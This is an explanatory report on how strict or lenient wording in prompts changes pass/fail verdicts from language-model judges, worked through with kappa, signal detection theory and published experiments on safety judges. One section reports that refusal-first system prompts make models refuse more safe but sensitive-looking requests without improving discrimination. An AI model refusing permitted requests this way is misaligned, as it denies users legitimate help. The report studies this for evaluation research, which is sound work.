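# How strict or lenient prompt wording changes the pass/fail labels that language models give

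## Pass/fail labels from a language model: the basic terms

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using a large language model to grade text that people would otherwise have to grade. The text may be an essay, a chatbot's answer to a customer, or the log of an AI agent booking a flight. The grade is often a one-word label, pass or fail. Researchers use these labels to compare AI systems, companies use them to check new versions of their products, and both use them to train smaller models. Often no expert has labeled the same items, and the model's labels are then used in place of expert labels.

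Whoever writes the instruction for each item can make it strict or lenient. "Strictly evaluate the answer" and "pass the answer if it is broadly right" are both reasonable instructions, but there is no reason to expect them to produce the same number of passes.

### How a label comes about

A pass/fail label requires an item, an instruction, a call to a model, and a way to read the verdict from the reply. *Model Grading*, a page by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical setup in the institute's evaluation software, Inspect. The item is a question plus an AI system's answer. Inspect pastes both into a template, along with a criterion (say, that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France) and an instruction to reason first and then finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. It sends the filled-in template to a model, then uses a search pattern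 to find the last grade in the reply, and that letter becomes the label. It uses the last one because an earlier "GRADE: C" may be an echo in the model's reasoning or a line from the answer itself.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave each model a question, a proposed answer and the verified correct answer, and asked it to answer TRUE or FALSE in short structured text that a program could read.

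Sometimes no label can be read from the output because the model refuses, rambles or gets the format wrong. Inspect leaves such an item without a score, drops it from the averages and does not retry. How often this happens depends on the model. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models follow research integrity norms, two models judged the same 21,600 responses. GPT-5.5 returned a readable verdict for 99.50% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 for 95.47%, which leaves 979 responses without a verdict from Claude. Depending on what they would have been, the missing verdicts could shift a reported percentage by up to four and a half points.

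In this report, a *judge* is a language model together with the prompt and settings it uses to label items. Changing the model, the prompt's wording or a setting creates a different judge, even if the team keeps the same name for it. Some of these choices are easy to make by accident. If an Inspect user doesn't specify a grading model, the software uses the model being evaluated, which then grades its own answers. Inspect also runs the grading model with its provider's default settings, which often include some randomness, so a borderline answer can get a different grade on a second run.

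The *pass rate* is the share of items that a judge gives a favourable verdict, such as pass, correct or safe. It is usually the headline figure.

### Gold labels and silver labels

Gold labels come from qualified people and serve as the reference, so any label that differs from them counts as an error. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes the usual way to get them. Domain experts label a carefully chosen subset of the texts under written guidelines, or the researchers take the label from an objective fact, such as a book's known author. The researchers keep this subset out of the prompt's examples and any training data. Otherwise the model has already seen some of the answers, and its measured agreement with the gold labels is too high.

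Who counts as qualified depends on the task. For web search, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, reserve the word "gold" for labels from the person who had the question. Nobody else knows exactly what that person was looking for, so even a well-trained outsider who disagrees with the searcher is wrong. Gold labels also need a task clear enough to have an answer. The test in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* is whether two domain experts, working separately, would reach the same pass/fail verdict.

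Silver labels come from a model or some other automatic process, and people use them where gold labels are missing, nearly always to save time and money. Anthropic calls human grading the gold standard but says it is expensive, slow and often requires access to experts at scale. *MegaWika 2* (2025) is a multilingual collection of Wikipedia articles and the sources they cite. To rate the quality of those sources in 50 languages, it gathered some human ratings, tuned its prompting to match them, and then used GPT-4o to rate 50,000 sources.

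The term "silver" indicates where a label came from, but it is a poor guide to how good the label is, partly because usage varies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which presents a method for labelling e-commerce data, reserves silver for high-confidence labels, typically from a consensus of several annotators or a highly reliable automatic procedure. It classes the output of weak models and rules of thumb as bronze, a lower grade. By that standard its own labels, an estimated 2.1% of which are still wrong, are near the top of the silver class. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a project that extracts descriptions of datasets from research papers, has a 500-paper silver set that is the raw output of one model with no human review, and it warns against treating this set as equivalent to gold. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of contradictions between biomedical abstracts, tested its labelling with a 72-billion-parameter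 model, then used a model about a tenth of that size for the full release to save time and money. It kept the same prompt and documented the change, but the trial results are for a different model from the one that produced the published labels.

Silver labels can also be used to train another model, which then produces silver labels of its own. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, coded a gold set by hand, checked that the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash could reproduce that coding, had it label a larger sample, and trained a smaller classifier on those labels. The study reports separate scores for DeepSeek against the human coding and for the classifier against DeepSeek's labels. Only the first score involves human judgment, so a classifier could do almost perfectly on the second while repeating DeepSeek's mistakes.

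### How often anyone checks

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that people have adopted model judges faster than they have examined whether the judges measure what they should. This seems right, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff write that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that use a model as judge explicitly validate it against human judgment.

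The original figure comes from *Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which collected 14,171 papers from four language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them down to 3,334 on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. In 254 of these, the researchers compared a model judge's results with people's. That is under 8% of the 3,334, but many of those papers had no model judge to validate. For instance, only 31 of the machine translation papers used one. The 254 are 59% of the 433 papers that had both a model judge and a human evaluation.

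So a little over three in five of the papers with a model judge report no check of it, rather than more than nine in ten. Of the 425 papers without a comparison, 246 had no human evaluation, and the other 179 had one but didn't compare its results with the judge's. The share of papers using a model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when 16% of all papers included a validation. Where researchers did compare the judge with people, agreement was moderate. The average correlation (1 would be a perfect match) ranged from 0.47 to 0.71 for overall quality, depending on the measure, and was about 0.35 for fluency.

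These counts are also silver labels, because Yang and colleagues had language models read the papers. They checked the models' answers against people's on 110 papers, and the final labels for whether a paper uses a model as judge matched in 95% of cases. They later asked a single model, with a new prompt, whether a paper compares its judge with people, and they report no human check of those answers. The count of 254 could therefore be off by an unmeasured amount.

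A proper check of a model's labels can be fairly small. For *SciIntBench*, three people independently labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, 200 from each of the five ways the test frames its requests, using the same rules as the judge models. GPT-5.5 agreed with the majority of the three on 90.8% of the 997 usable cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 91.5% of the 973 for which it gave a readable verdict. Agreement was lowest on the covertly worded requests, both among the people and between people and models.

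### Two prompts for one task

Now take an invented case without any such check. A company's support chatbot has answered 1,000 questions from customers, and for each question there is a help page that settles it. The company wants to know what share of the answers is acceptable, and no specialist has time to read them. One member of the team writes a strict prompt:

> Strictly evaluate the chatbot's answer against the help page. Pass it only if every statement is correct and nothing the customer needs is missing. If you are in doubt, fail it. End with one word: PASS or FAIL.

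A colleague writes a relaxed prompt:

> Evaluate the chatbot's answer against the help page. Pass it if the main point is right, even if a detail is missing or loosely worded. If in doubt, pass it. End with one word: PASS or FAIL.

The model, its settings and the 1,000 answers stay the same. Only the wording differs, in three ways at once: the word "strictly", the list of what an answer must contain, and the rule for doubtful cases. Prompts in real use can be strict without a word like "strictly". For example, the longest prompt that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested includes a rule that one critical error makes the whole response false, however plausible its final answer looks.

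Thomas and colleagues describe how to choose a prompt using gold labels. They take careful feedback from real searchers, then select the model and prompt whose labels agree with it best. They also found that simple paraphrases of a prompt changed the model's performance unpredictably, which is a reason not to trust one's own sense of which wording reads better. The company in the example has no gold labels, so it can only run both prompts and look at the results.

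### One thousand answers, labelled twice

Suppose every verdict is readable and the labels come out like this:

| | Strict prompt: pass | Strict prompt: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relaxed prompt: pass** | 490 | 210 | 700 |
| **Relaxed prompt: fail** | 10 | 290 | 300 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is 700/1,000 = 70% under the relaxed prompt and 500/1,000 = 50% under the strict one. The chatbot is the same in both cases, but a manager who sees only the 70% figure will think better of it than one who sees only the 50% figure.

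The two prompts give the same label to 490 + 290 = 780 answers, so the *raw agreement* is 0.78. The remaining 220 answers flip, meaning their label changes with the prompt.

Raw agreement flatters judges that happen to favour the same verdict. A judge that passed everything without looking would agree with the relaxed prompt on 70% of the answers. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a section of his textbook on medical statistics, makes the point with an observer who always answers "no" and still agrees with a colleague on 80 cases out of 100, because the colleague says "no" most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the raw agreement, p, with the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance if they kept their pass rates but gave out their passes without regard to each other, pₑ:

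κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. Two labellers who always agree get κ = 1, and two whose labels are unrelated get κ = 0.

For the chatbot's answers, chance alone would have both prompts pass 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35 of them and both fail 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, so pₑ = 0.50. Then

κ = (0.78 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.56.

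The judge that passes everything has a raw agreement of 0.70 with the relaxed prompt. Its chance agreement is also 0.70, so its kappa is 0.

Bland reprints two verbal scales, and both call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", which includes the 0.56 here. His formula gives a standard error of about 0.026 for these numbers, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.61, which just reaches the next higher band. He treats the scales only as a guide, because how much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for. Kappa also depends on the pass rates, which matters when one prompt is stricter than the other.

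Kappas also differ in what they compare. The 0.857 and 0.868 in *SciIntBench* measure how well each of two judges agreed with the majority verdict of three people. The 0.56 measures agreement between two judges, with neither serving as the reference.

The company has three questions. The first is how much wording changes the pass rate. The difference in the table is 20 percentage points, but those numbers are invented, and only experiments can measure the effect on real judges. The second is whether the difference is larger than the random variation between two runs of the same prompt. The third is whether the agreement between the prompts shows which of them is right. The 210 answers that only the relaxed prompt passes could be bad answers that it should have failed or good answers that the strict prompt should have passed, and kappa would be 0.56 in either case.

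## What a strictness instruction changes: the threshold, the standard or the ability to tell good from bad

An instruction to be strict can lower a pass rate in three ways. For example, one of the 1,000 chatbot answers correctly explains how to return a parcel but leaves out the 30-day limit given on the help page.

A strictness instruction may raise the *threshold*, so that the judge keeps the same standard but requires more evidence before it passes an answer. If the judge was only fairly confident that the parcel answer was good, it now fails the answer.

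The instruction may instead change the *standard*, which is the definition of a good answer. If a good answer has to mention every time limit, the parcel answer is bad, and the judge can label it bad with complete confidence.

A strictness instruction may instead change *discrimination*, how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. A judge under a strict prompt might compare the answer with the help page line by line and catch a wrong phone number it would otherwise have missed. It might also report faults that aren't there.

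Any of these could take the pass rate from 70% to 50%, and the pass rate alone doesn't show which one did.

### Signal detection theory

Psychologists had the same problem with human observers. *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) examined how people detect light signals against a uniformly lit background. Someone who often reports a light may have sharp eyes or may just be quick to say yes, and signal detection theory separates these two possibilities.

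In signal detection theory, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, an observer says yes when internal evidence, such as how guilty a defendant seems to a juror, exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. The evidence is noisy, and its values form one bell curve over the cases where the signal is present and another, centred lower, over the cases where it is absent. Because the curves overlap, no cut-off avoids every error. Lowering the cut-off produces more correct yeses (hits) but also more wrong ones (false alarms). Getting more hits and fewer false alarms at once requires reducing the overlap.

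For a pass/fail judge, good answers are the signals and "pass" is the yes. The hit rate, H, is then the judge's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of bad answers that it passes, or one minus its specificity. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) uses this arrangement to analyse 14 judge models that can process images as well as text. The two measures are

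d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.95) ≈ 1.64. The first measure, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the judge can't tell good answers from bad. The second, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means a lean towards passing and a positive c a lean towards failing.

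The closest human parallel to a strict prompt is probably a court's instruction to a jury. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a 1976 analysis in which the court's definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also describe radiologists in the 1940s who sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they had different cut-offs.

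### The 1,000 answers with the truth known

Suppose a specialist has now read all 1,000 answers and found 600 good and 400 bad. The labels from the two prompts then break down like this:

| | Relaxed prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers passed (of 600) | 570 | 480 |
| Bad answers passed (of 400) | 130 | 20 |
| Sensitivity, H | 95% | 80% |
| Share of bad answers passed, F | 32.5% | 5% |
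| Pass rate | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 86% |
| d′ | 2.10 | 2.49 |
| c | −0.60 | 0.40 |

For the relaxed prompt, z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.325) = −0.454, so d′ = 1.645 + 0.454 = 2.10 and c = −½(1.645 − 0.454) = −0.60. The same formulas give the values in the strict column.

The pass rate follows from the other figures by an identity:

pass rate = (share of good answers × H) + (share of bad answers × F)

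That gives a pass rate of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.70 for the relaxed prompt and 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50 for the strict one. The true share of good answers is 60%, so the relaxed prompt's pass rate is ten points too high and the strict prompt's is ten points too low. A third prompt could have a 60% pass rate by passing 540 good answers and 60 bad ones, and still mislabel 120 answers.

The specialist's reading also implies that 90 to 100 of the 210 answers that only the relaxed prompt passes are good, and the other 110 to 120 are bad. The exact split depends on how many of the 10 answers that only the strict prompt passes are good. Of the answers the relaxed prompt passes, the strict prompt therefore rejects slightly more bad ones than good ones.

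Accuracy barely changes between the two prompts, though the kind of error does. With the relaxed prompt, the model makes 160 errors, of which 130 are bad answers passed. With the strict prompt, it makes 140, of which 120 are good answers failed. For this reason, *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether a computer-using agent has finished its task, plots how often each judge is right about finished tasks against how often it is right about failed ones. Most of the judges are lenient, recognizing nearly all the successes but passing many failures.

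Which errors are worse depends on what the labels are for. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, similarly argues that judges who differ in leniency can be equally rational and simply differ in which error they prefer, jailing people who would not have reoffended or releasing people who will. The strict prompt avoids passing 110 bad answers but fails 90 more good ones, so it is the better choice for the company if passing a bad answer is more than about 0.8 times as harmful as failing a good one.

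### Did discrimination change at all?

Between the two prompts, the threshold (c) moves by 1.0 and discrimination (d′) rises by 0.4, so the threshold changes more. The rise in d′ still looks like a real improvement. The strict prompt passes 480 good answers and 20 bad ones, whereas the formula predicts that raising the threshold enough to pass only 20 bad answers, with d′ still at 2.1, would have let through only 405 good ones.

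However, this calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which Stanislaw and Todorov call particularly suspect. In *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, Swets (1986) collected data from psychology experiments and practical diagnosis and plotted z(H) against z(F) as the cut-off varied. The points fitted straight lines well, but the slopes differed, whereas equal widths would always give a slope of 1.

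In the example, the slope between the two points is (1.645 − 0.842) / (−0.454 + 1.645) = 0.67. The slope equals the width of the curve for bad answers divided by the width of the curve for good ones. So if the evidence varies about one and a half times as much among good answers as among bad ones, moving the cut-off along the same pair of curves explains all the numbers, and discrimination hasn't changed.

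Two points aren't enough to tell which reading is right. The company can have the judge grade from 1 to 6 instead of pass or fail. Each prompt then gives five points, one for each possible cut-off between grades, and the company can see whether the strict and relaxed points lie on one curve or two.

### Threshold and discrimination in language models

The most direct evidence on this question for language models comes from refusals. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sent 13 models a mix of unsafe requests and safe ones that look sensitive. They varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before the user's message. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

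The study compared eight types of prompt. It measured the threshold for refusing as c, where a lower value means more refusals. Average c was 0.30 under prompts that put refusing first and 0.55 under those that put answering first, and all 13 models had a lower c under the refusal-first prompts. The ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, measured as d′, was 2.46 under the answer-first prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. Most other differences in d′ weren't statistically significant, and their direction varied from model to model. The type of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for d′. More explicit prompts, including some with the rule "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default", made models more willing to refuse without reliably making them better at telling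 safe from unsafe.

The gaps in c (0.25) and d′ (0.21) are about the same size, but the threshold moved in the same direction every time, which favours it as the explanation. The data are limited, because the three proprietary models in the study got only 28 to 30 requests each and a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did the first round of labelling refusals. Refusing a request is also a different task from marking an answer.

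A strict prompt may not always move the threshold alone. In experiments with people, changing the payoffs moves the threshold but not the ability to tell signal from noise. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, works the same way for models that answer factual questions. Temperature changed both the threshold and the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This is because the model generates the answer whose correctness is in question, so temperature also changes the evidence.

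Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, so the verdict depends on that reasoning as well as on the text being judged. A strict prompt can change the reasoning. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, one model under a strict persona began to second-guess correct verdicts and fail good solutions when it had 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) to reason with. With a limit of 10 tokens, the strict persona had almost no effect. This only suggests that the model became worse at telling good solutions from bad, because a higher threshold would also make it fail more good solutions. To distinguish between these explanations, one would also need to know how many bad solutions the model passed.

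### Forms of strict wording

Prompt writers can ask for strictness in at least five ways:

| Form | Stricter | More relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Adverb | "Strictly evaluate the answer." | "Evaluate the answer." |
| Persona | "You are a demanding examiner." | "You are a generous examiner." |
| Words of obligation | "The agent must not share private data." | "The agent should avoid sharing private data." |
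| Size of fault | "Fail it for any violation." | "Fail it for clear and significant violations." |
| Default when in doubt | "If in doubt, fail it." | "If in doubt, pass it." |

An instruction about which label to give when unsure comes closest to changing only the threshold, because it leaves the standard alone. An instruction about how serious a fault must be to fail an item changes the standard. Even a judge that is certain it has found a trivial violation should fail the item if told to fail any violation, and pass it if told to fail only serious ones.

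Changes to words of obligation are harder to classify. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had people compare pairs of safety rules on six points, including the force of the obligation, who has to prove what, and the default in uncertain cases. In some pairs, the researchers had deliberately changed "must not" to "should avoid" or moved the description of safe conduct ahead of the description of unsafe conduct. The annotators found all six points unchanged in 30% of those pairs. If people often see no difference in meaning, it isn't obvious how a model should respond to the change in wording.

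An adverb or a persona is even less specific, since it doesn't state what to be strict about. The lenient persona in *SLMJury* did give some detail, telling the judge to "give partial credit" and "not penalize minor errors". The task was to decide whether a solution was correct, but under this persona one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, started to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. *SLMJury* interprets this as the model judging whether the attempt was reasonable instead of whether the answer was correct. If so, the persona replaced the standard instead of lowering the threshold. The best judges in the same tests gave almost the same results under all six personas.

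Real prompts usually combine several forms. Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient safety policy covering the same six kinds of misconduct, and say the two differ only in threshold. Under the strict policy, sharing user data is unsafe unless the user has explicitly authorized "that exact recipient". Under the lenient one, it is unsafe when there is clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient, or when the disclosure causes significant harm. If the agent's record contains nothing about authorization and the disclosure was harmless, the strict policy makes it unsafe and the lenient policy makes it safe, even for a judge with no doubt about what happened. They use "threshold" to mean how much risk a policy tolerates, which in this report's terms is mostly a matter of the standard.

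The company's strict prompt also combines different kinds of instruction. The word "strictly" is ambiguous, the requirement that nothing is missing changes the standard, and the rule for doubtful cases moves the threshold.

A strict instruction could also try to improve the judge's ability to tell good from bad. In *OSReward*, two-thirds of all the judges' errors are unfinished tasks accepted as finished. The paper suggests that telling the judge to check explicitly for completion may help more than combining several judges, but leaves this for future work. Such an instruction tells the judge what to look for, so I expect it would raise d′ more than the word "strictly" does.

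### Cases where "strict" is unclear

Strictness lowers the pass rate, but if the positive label is a fault, such as "unsafe" or "contains an error", a strict prompt should produce more positive labels. Counting "fail" as yes also reverses the sign of c. In the example, the strict prompt would then have a hit rate of 380/400 and a false-alarm rate of 120/600, so its d′ would still be 2.49 but its c would be −0.40. Anyone comparing c between two papers needs to check what counted as yes in each. The wording of a strictness instruction can also be ambiguous. "Apply the definition of hate speech strictly" might mean flagging every borderline post, or flagging only posts that meet every part of the definition.

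A strictness instruction can also leave it unclear whether the judge should follow the letter of a rule or its purpose. Suppose the prompt is "Fail the answer if it makes a false statement about refunds", and the chatbot responds to a question about refunds with a correct paragraph about delivery times. The answer passes by the letter of the rule because it contains no false statement about refunds, but it fails by the rule's purpose because the customer has learned nothing about them. A judge that takes "strictly" to mean "follow the rule exactly" would pass this answer, so adding "strictly" to the prompt could raise the pass rate.

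Sometimes nearly every item is clearly right or wrong, so moving the threshold can change few labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave their judges the verified answers, and accuracy averaged 96.5% across 60 combinations of model, prompt and scale, with a low of 92.7%. All the judges agreed on most of the items, 429 in total. On the few items where they nearly agreed, the judges differed in leniency, with some erring only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones.

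Signal detection theory predicts that shifting the threshold (c) changes the pass rate less when the model is better at telling good answers from bad (a higher d′). If 60% of answers are good, moving c from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers the pass rate by 23 percentage points at d′ = 2.1, but by only 6 at d′ = 4. Strict wording may therefore have little effect in a test on questions with one checkable answer, but that result wouldn't carry over to essays or customer service, where good and bad answers are harder to tell apart.

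### Do the two prompts ask different questions?

One could object that this analysis wrongly treats disagreement between labels as error. The strict prompt requires an answer to be complete and entirely correct, while the relaxed prompt requires only that its main point be right. An answer can meet the relaxed standard but not the strict one, and then both labels are correct.

Weng and colleagues accept part of this. They point out that most studies of prompt wording use tasks whose right answer doesn't depend on the wording, whereas a judge's policy defines the correct verdict. Human labels can also depend on the policy. One of their sources, a collection of AI agent records called ASSEBench, has two human labels for each of 1,476 records, one given under a strict protocol and one under a lenient protocol. The two labels differ for about 10% of the records, and both can be correct under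 their own protocols.

The objection also affects the chatbot numbers, because the specialist's count of 600 good answers reflects only one standard. Suppose 100 of those answers lack a detail that the strict prompt requires, and the judge fails 95 of them under that prompt. By the strict prompt's standard, only 500 answers are good. The judge passes 475 of these (95%) and 25 of the other 500 (5%), which gives a d′ of 3.29 and a c of 0. The judge's labels are the same as before, but it no longer appears to lean towards failing answers.

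So d′ and c always depend on whose standard the gold labels follow. But the objection doesn't help the company much, because it has to decide what "acceptable" means to find out what share of the answers is acceptable. If the company uses the specialist's definition, the strict prompt's 120 rejections of good answers are errors, even if the judge followed its instructions faithfully. If the company reports 50% without saying that this is the share of complete answers, readers will probably misinterpret the figure.

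The objection also can't explain every flip. An entirely correct and complete answer must have its main point right, so any answer that meets the strict standard also meets the relaxed one. But 10 of the 1,000 answers pass under the strict prompt and fail under the relaxed one. For each of these, at least one of the two labels is wrong, whichever question the company meant to ask.

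## Experiments that ask the model to be strict or lenient

In the chatbot example, 220 of 1,000 answers get different labels under the strict and relaxed prompts, and 210 of those pass only under the relaxed prompt. Real experiments have produced much larger and much smaller differences. In one, 71% of a judge's labels changed between a strict and a lenient prompt. In another, a judge's accuracy was almost identical under both.

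### A strict and a lenient policy for the same records

Weng and colleagues asked language models to judge from records of AI agents at work whether each agent had behaved safely. The main judges were four small, inexpensive models of the kind companies use for bulk checking. Each labelled 200 records from ASSEBench under a strict safety policy and again under a lenient one, at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. The researchers later added a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

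The strict policy contained phrases such as "must not", "any" and "no exceptions", and an instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy contained "should avoid", "clearly and significantly" and "where reasonable", and an instruction to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. The two policies therefore differ in how strongly they word obligations, how serious a fault must be to count, and which label the judge should favour when unsure.

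Weng and colleagues call a record clear if its strict and lenient human labels in ASSEBench agree, and ambiguous if they differ. The reported percentages imply 150 clear and 50 ambiguous records. The table shows how many of each judge's labels changed between the strict and lenient policies.

| Judge | All records | Clear records | Ambiguous records | Changes from safe (strict) to unsafe (lenient) |
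|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | not reported | not reported | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% | 0 |

Almost every change went from "unsafe" under the strict policy to "safe" under the lenient one, so the pass rates rose by 32 to 70.5 percentage points. The paper doesn't give the pass rates themselves, but DeepSeek's rise of 70.5 points means it passed at most 29.5% of the records under the strict policy and at least 70.5% under the lenient one. A report based on DeepSeek's labels could describe the same agents as mostly unsafe or mostly safe, depending on the policy.

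The effect also appeared with other records and other policies. On 150 records from ATBench, a different collection, the four small judges changed 25% to 71% of their labels. With a second pair of policies, built from ASSEBench's own list of risks, they changed 45% to 60%. No label changed in the unexpected direction in either test. The size of the effect was less stable. In a later repeat of the original comparison, Claude Haiku changed 24% of its labels instead of 32%, and DeepSeek 62% instead of 70.5%. The providers may have updated the models between runs.

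The consistent direction of the changes shows that the judges respond to the policy, but they could be responding too much. Weng and colleagues say the size of the change should be proportional to the difference between the policies, but they measure only the direction of the change, so a judge that called every record unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the lenient one would get a perfect score.

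The human labels offer a rough check, because a judge that responded to strictness as the human annotators did would change its label on the 50 ambiguous records and keep it on the 150 clear ones. The judges changed their labels more often on ambiguous records than on clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points. But 64% to 73% of each small judge's changes were on clear records, where one of its two labels must contradict both human labels. The small judges also kept their label on 22% to 66% of the ambiguous records.

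A judge that changes its label on a clear record isn't always making a mistake. The annotators followed ASSEBench's protocols, and the policies that Weng and colleagues wrote may be further apart than those protocols are. An agent could break a "no exceptions" rule and still be safe by both of ASSEBench's standards. If the human labels are treated as correct, though, the judges are far more sensitive to strictness than the annotators were.

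### Rewording that keeps the policy the same

Weng and colleagues also tested changes in wording that shouldn't affect the verdict. They started from a base policy with six criteria and had another model rewrite it in three ways. The first changed the grammar, for example from active to passive voice. The second used synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved exceptions to the front. All three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the meaning, and the researchers replaced the 3% that failed.

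A judge can also change its label when the prompt stays the same. To allow for this, the researchers ran the base prompt three times and subtracted the rate of disagreement between runs, which ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. Without this correction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked almost as sensitive to rewording as DeepSeek and Gemini.

The next table applies the same subtraction to the strict and lenient policies, so all its figures are percentages of labels changed beyond rerun noise.

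| Judge | Strict to lenient policy | Average of the three rewrites | Rewrite with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.5 | 3.5 | 9.1 (exceptions) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54.7 | 1.1 | 2.7 (exceptions) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 52.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 (grammar) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.9 | 7.6 | 10.4 (grammar) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 3.6 | 6.4 (exceptions) |

The paper's abstract gives 9.1% as the largest effect of a rewrite, but its results include 10.4% for Gemini. Gemini's figures are also the least certain, because it often returned output that the software couldn't read. Counting those cases as changed labels would raise its average from 7.6% to 26.6%.

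Weng and colleagues' figures show that judges respond much more strongly to real changes in policy than to meaningless rewrites, which contradicts their conclusion that judges respond to both "with comparable strength". The difference was smallest for Gemini, where the change of policy had more than three times the effect of the worst rewrite. For GPT-5.4-mini it had about 20 times the effect. GPT-5.6-sol changed most of its labels when the policy changed, and rewording had no effect on them beyond noise.

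The paper also reports that 18% to 43% of the changes across its rewrites were "unreasonable", meaning that they happened on clear records under a rewrite that kept the meaning. This isn't strong support, because chance alone would produce a similar share. Three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, and two-thirds of the ASSEBench records in this test were clear for DeepSeek and Claude Haiku. If changes fell at random, 3/5 × 2/3 = 40% of them would count as unreasonable for these two models. The reported shares are 43% for DeepSeek and 31% for Claude Haiku. For GPT-5.4-mini, half the records were clear, so chance would give 30%, and the reported share is 18%.

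These shares also include label changes that happen when the same prompt is rerun, so GPT-5.6-sol can have 31% unreasonable changes even though rewording changed its labels no more often than repetition did. The paper combines its tests into a score from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6-sol scores 0.54, which the paper describes as "fragile", and it loses points only because of that 31%.

A single changed label doesn't show whether the policy's meaning or its phrasing caused the change, and an effect of 3% to 8% is large enough to matter when two systems have similar pass rates. In one case, an agent republished a public-health article, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also answered "safe" in all three runs of the base prompt and with the grammatical rewrite. With synonyms, or with the exceptions moved to the front, it answered "unsafe" and cited copyright.

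The judge most sensitive to rewording also differs between policies. Among the four small judges, GPT-5.4-mini showed the smallest average effect under the first policy and the largest, 6.1%, under the second. A team that finds its judge robust under one policy would have to test it again after writing a new one.

In a further test, the researchers added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a note about its last review. This changed 2.5% to 10.5% of labels before any correction for noise. Across the four small judges, 35 labels went from safe to unsafe and 8 went the other way, so the judges became slightly stricter even though the added text contained no instruction to do so.

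### Personas when the correct answer is known

*SLMJury* tested strict and lenient wording on questions where the correct verdict doesn't depend on the prompt, unlike in Weng and colleagues' experiment, where the policy determines it. The judge saw a question from a mathematics, science or general reasoning test, the correct answer, and another model's solution. Its instructions were to "focus only on the final answer" and decide whether that answer matched the correct one. A program compared the two answers to produce the reference verdicts.

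The personas came in a separate message before this prompt. The strict one began "You are a highly critical academic reviewer" and included instructions to penalize vagueness and missing steps, and to lower the score if uncertain. The lenient one described "a supportive teacher grading student work". Five judges ran with each persona at two token limits: 10, enough for a one-word verdict, and 8,192, which left room for reasoning. Each figure below is the percentage accuracy over 64,824 verdicts.

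| Judge | Token limit | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10 | 86.79 | 86.67 | 76.59 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8,192 | 83.70 | 78.34 | 81.26 |
| Phi-4-mini | 10 | 88.22 | 86.86 | 86.93 |
| Phi-4-mini | 8,192 | 87.61 | 75.70 | 86.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 87.56 | 89.02 | 89.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8,192 | 87.81 | 87.71 | 87.79 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 89.55 | 89.80 | 89.33 |
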